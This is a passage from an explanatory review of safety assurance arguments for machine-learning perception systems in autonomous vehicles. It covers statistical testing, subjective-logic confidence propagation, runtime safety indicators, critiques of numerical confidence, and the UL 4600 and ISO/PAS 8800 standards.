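The last column uses the 3/p rule for 95% confidence. Moving to the private road makes the test 100 times smaller, and the developers can check this reduction by counting people on the road. They must also ensure that the car stays on that road and that the road doesn't become busier.

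The radar's contribution is harder to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the radar catches 95% of misses, the team would need to see it catch 59 in a row. A detector that misses one person in 5,000 would need about 295,000 encounters to produce 59 misses, so the team would need almost as much testing as it would for the detector without radar. It could produce misses faster with difficult or artificial inputs, but would then have to argue that the radar catches natural misses equally well.

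Burton and Herd find similar problems with alarms for unfamiliar inputs. "Unfamiliar" is as hard to define as "pedestrian", such inputs are rare, and the share of dangerous errors they cause may be unknown. Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests, including some with artificial data, and experiments to find out whether unfamiliar inputs cause the errors.

Simplifying the task removes some of these questions. If the detector has to find every obstacle, human or not, the developers no longer need a complete definition of a pedestrian. But the car then can't treat a child differently from a rubbish bin, so it has to be cautious around both and will probably stop more often than necessary.

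Such restrictions have made a convincing argument possible in at least one case, a simple function that controls a car's chassis. Burton and Herd cite earlier work on this function, in which the developers could establish the important properties of both the model and its environment with high certainty. They think a convincing argument may also be possible when the task is well defined but the model is opaque, or when the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the model well. When the environment, the task and the model are all highly uncertain, they consider such an argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". They recommend starting with tight restrictions and relaxing them as evidence from use accumulates.

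### Passing confidence up an argument

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate how doubts about individual pieces of evidence affect the top claim. Every claim and piece of evidence gets a subjective logic opinion, which divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Each link in the argument also needs two opinions, one on whether the conclusion would hold if its support were sound and one on whether it would hold if the support were not. In ordinary probabilities, the calculation weights these two by the chances that the support is and isn't sound, then adds them, like the earlier sum for a contract whose assumptions may fail.

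Suppose a piece of evidence has a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and its link to the conclusion has a belief of 0.95. If the conclusion fails without the evidence, the conclusion gets a belief of about 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14.

When a claim has several supports, the method combines them according to their role. It multiplies opinions when every sub-claim must hold, and uses a version of "or" when any one is enough. When several sources support the same claim, it adds their evidence if they are independent and averages it if they are not.

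In an example with two hazards, Herd and colleagues give every link a belief of 0.95. Even with perfect evidence, these links limit belief in the top claim to 0.86, with the rest left as uncertainty. With mixed evidence, belief falls to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. The 0.95 is an assumption, and if a link runs from a recall score to a claim about risk, it replaces the missing correlation. The method makes the assumption visible and lets engineers vary it, but gives no evidence that it is right.

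Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often violate the independence assumption because several metrics use the same dataset or model. If a team calculated two scores from the same 2,440 objects and added up the evidence, it would count 4,880 observations and halve the stated uncertainty without any new data.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply subjective logic to a traffic-cone detector. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. From these counts alone, they calculate a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. They then add uncertainty by judgement, partly because they may know too little about the dataset's quality.

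The amount of uncertainty added can matter more than the data. If an assessor raised the uncertainty to 0.05 and kept the ratio of hits to misses, the estimated recall would fall to 93%, and the opinion would be as uncertain as one based on 38 cones. At 0.1, the estimate would be 91% and the equivalent sample would be 18 cones. The assessor can't tell from the 2,440 results which figure is right. Adding some uncertainty is still more honest than reporting 0.0008, which allows only for the size of the sample.

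Herd and Heinemann also update the opinion during use, with a safety performance indicator. In a driving simulator, a monitor examines windows of ten frames and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Windows without violations raise confidence gradually, while any violation lowers it immediately. They chose this rule over a standard Bayesian update to respond quickly to danger. The rule suits an alarm, but it makes the confidence value harder to interpret as the chance that the claim is true.

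The indicator also has the usual weaknesses of a proxy. A detector that missed four cones in every ten would never trigger a violation, so confidence in its performance would keep rising. The published procedure counts a frame with no cones as a success, so an empty road would raise confidence too. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. The monitor gets the cones' true positions from the simulator, so on a real road it would need another way to locate them.

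### Criticism of numerical confidence

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence and found counterexamples to nine. Most proponents supported their method with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. One group ran an experiment with 31 master's students, whose judgements typically differed from the method's results by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on a five-step scale. But the group also used these students' answers to set the method's parameters. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to release a critical system.

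In many of their counterexamples, an average hides a serious weakness. If a developer has 99% confidence in the control of 19 hazards and 10% in the control of another, the average is about 95%, although the system may well be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should first check whether an argument is logically sound, and that they would reject this one because they couldn't accept the weak claim as true. That check would catch a claim at 10%, but an assessor might accept one at 80%, and the average would then hide its weakness.

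The result can also depend on how the argument is divided. Two claims held with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence. A better answer is to weight each claim by its share of the risk, which their formula allows. Ten parts of one claim would then have the same total weight as the whole, although someone would still have to estimate the shares.

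The choice of formula matters just as much. Bloomfield and Rushby combine three supporting claims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in several ways:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and their doubts may add up | 0.55 |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | 0.85 |
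| Each supports the whole conclusion, with complete overlap | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole conclusion independently | 0.997 |

An engineer who confuses the last two rows understates the remaining doubt by a factor of about 30.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that words can mislead as well. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. In their example against numbers, managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend numbers mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points, after a logical review. Graydon and Holloway object mainly to using unvalidated numbers for release decisions, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

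A confidence figure is itself a proxy for the chance that the safety claim is true. Validating such figures would require collecting many past arguments and checking whether claims rated at 90% turned out to be true about nine times in ten. Until someone does this, engineers can use the figures to decide which evidence to collect next, but not to establish that a system meets a risk limit.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask of developers

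According to Herd and Heinemann, an argument is valid under UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, only if evidence supports every claim and factual, objective data support the evidence. The standard distinguishes safety performance indicators from general performance measures. If an indicator breaches its threshold, the claim it belongs to is violated. A developer who chooses recall as an indicator therefore has to state which claim it tests and what value would refute that claim.

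Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must justify the requirements they set for an AI system. This opens their choice of metric to challenge, but a developer could comply without showing that the metric correlates with harm. The cone monitor, for example, has a claim, a threshold and objective data, but could still miss a steady loss of performance. An assessor would need to ask why the metric would breach the threshold before the risk became unacceptable.

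### Whether to require a correlation before release

The case against requiring a demonstrated correlation is that the requirement can be circular, because developers can measure how scores relate to rare harms only after several versions have been in use. A regulator who insisted on this evidence first would have kept Waymo's taxis off the road, although they later had far fewer injury crashes than would be expected of human drivers. Delay can therefore lead to avoidable deaths. A strict rule would also favour established companies, since a newcomer has no earlier versions to compare.

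On the other side, expert judgement leaves the risk unknown in the cases where the experts are wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

- P(ok) is the probability that the safety argument is correct.
- R(ok) is the risk if it is correct.
- R(not ok) is the risk if it is not.

Suppose an argument supports a rate of one hazardous failure per million km, experts are 99% confident in it, and the rate would be one per thousand km if they were wrong. The expected rate is about 11 per million km, and over 90% of it comes from the 1% chance of error, so 99% confidence is too low to support a limit of one per million km. For a new kind of system, R(not ok), the failure rate if the argument is wrong, may also be little more than a guess.

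A limited trial with safety drivers can reduce this problem. If the system failed once per 1,000 km, a 10,000 km trial would almost certainly reveal it, and the drivers might prevent most of the harm. But a system that failed once per 100,000 km, ten times the limit, would have a 90% chance of completing the same trial without failing. Judgement and a successful trial can therefore justify a somewhat larger trial, but not a claim that the system meets its limit.

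This gradual approach works when early failures are survivable and the developer can withdraw the system. It works much less well for an AI model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, because a single failure could be unacceptable and a trial with no failures would provide little evidence about the risk.
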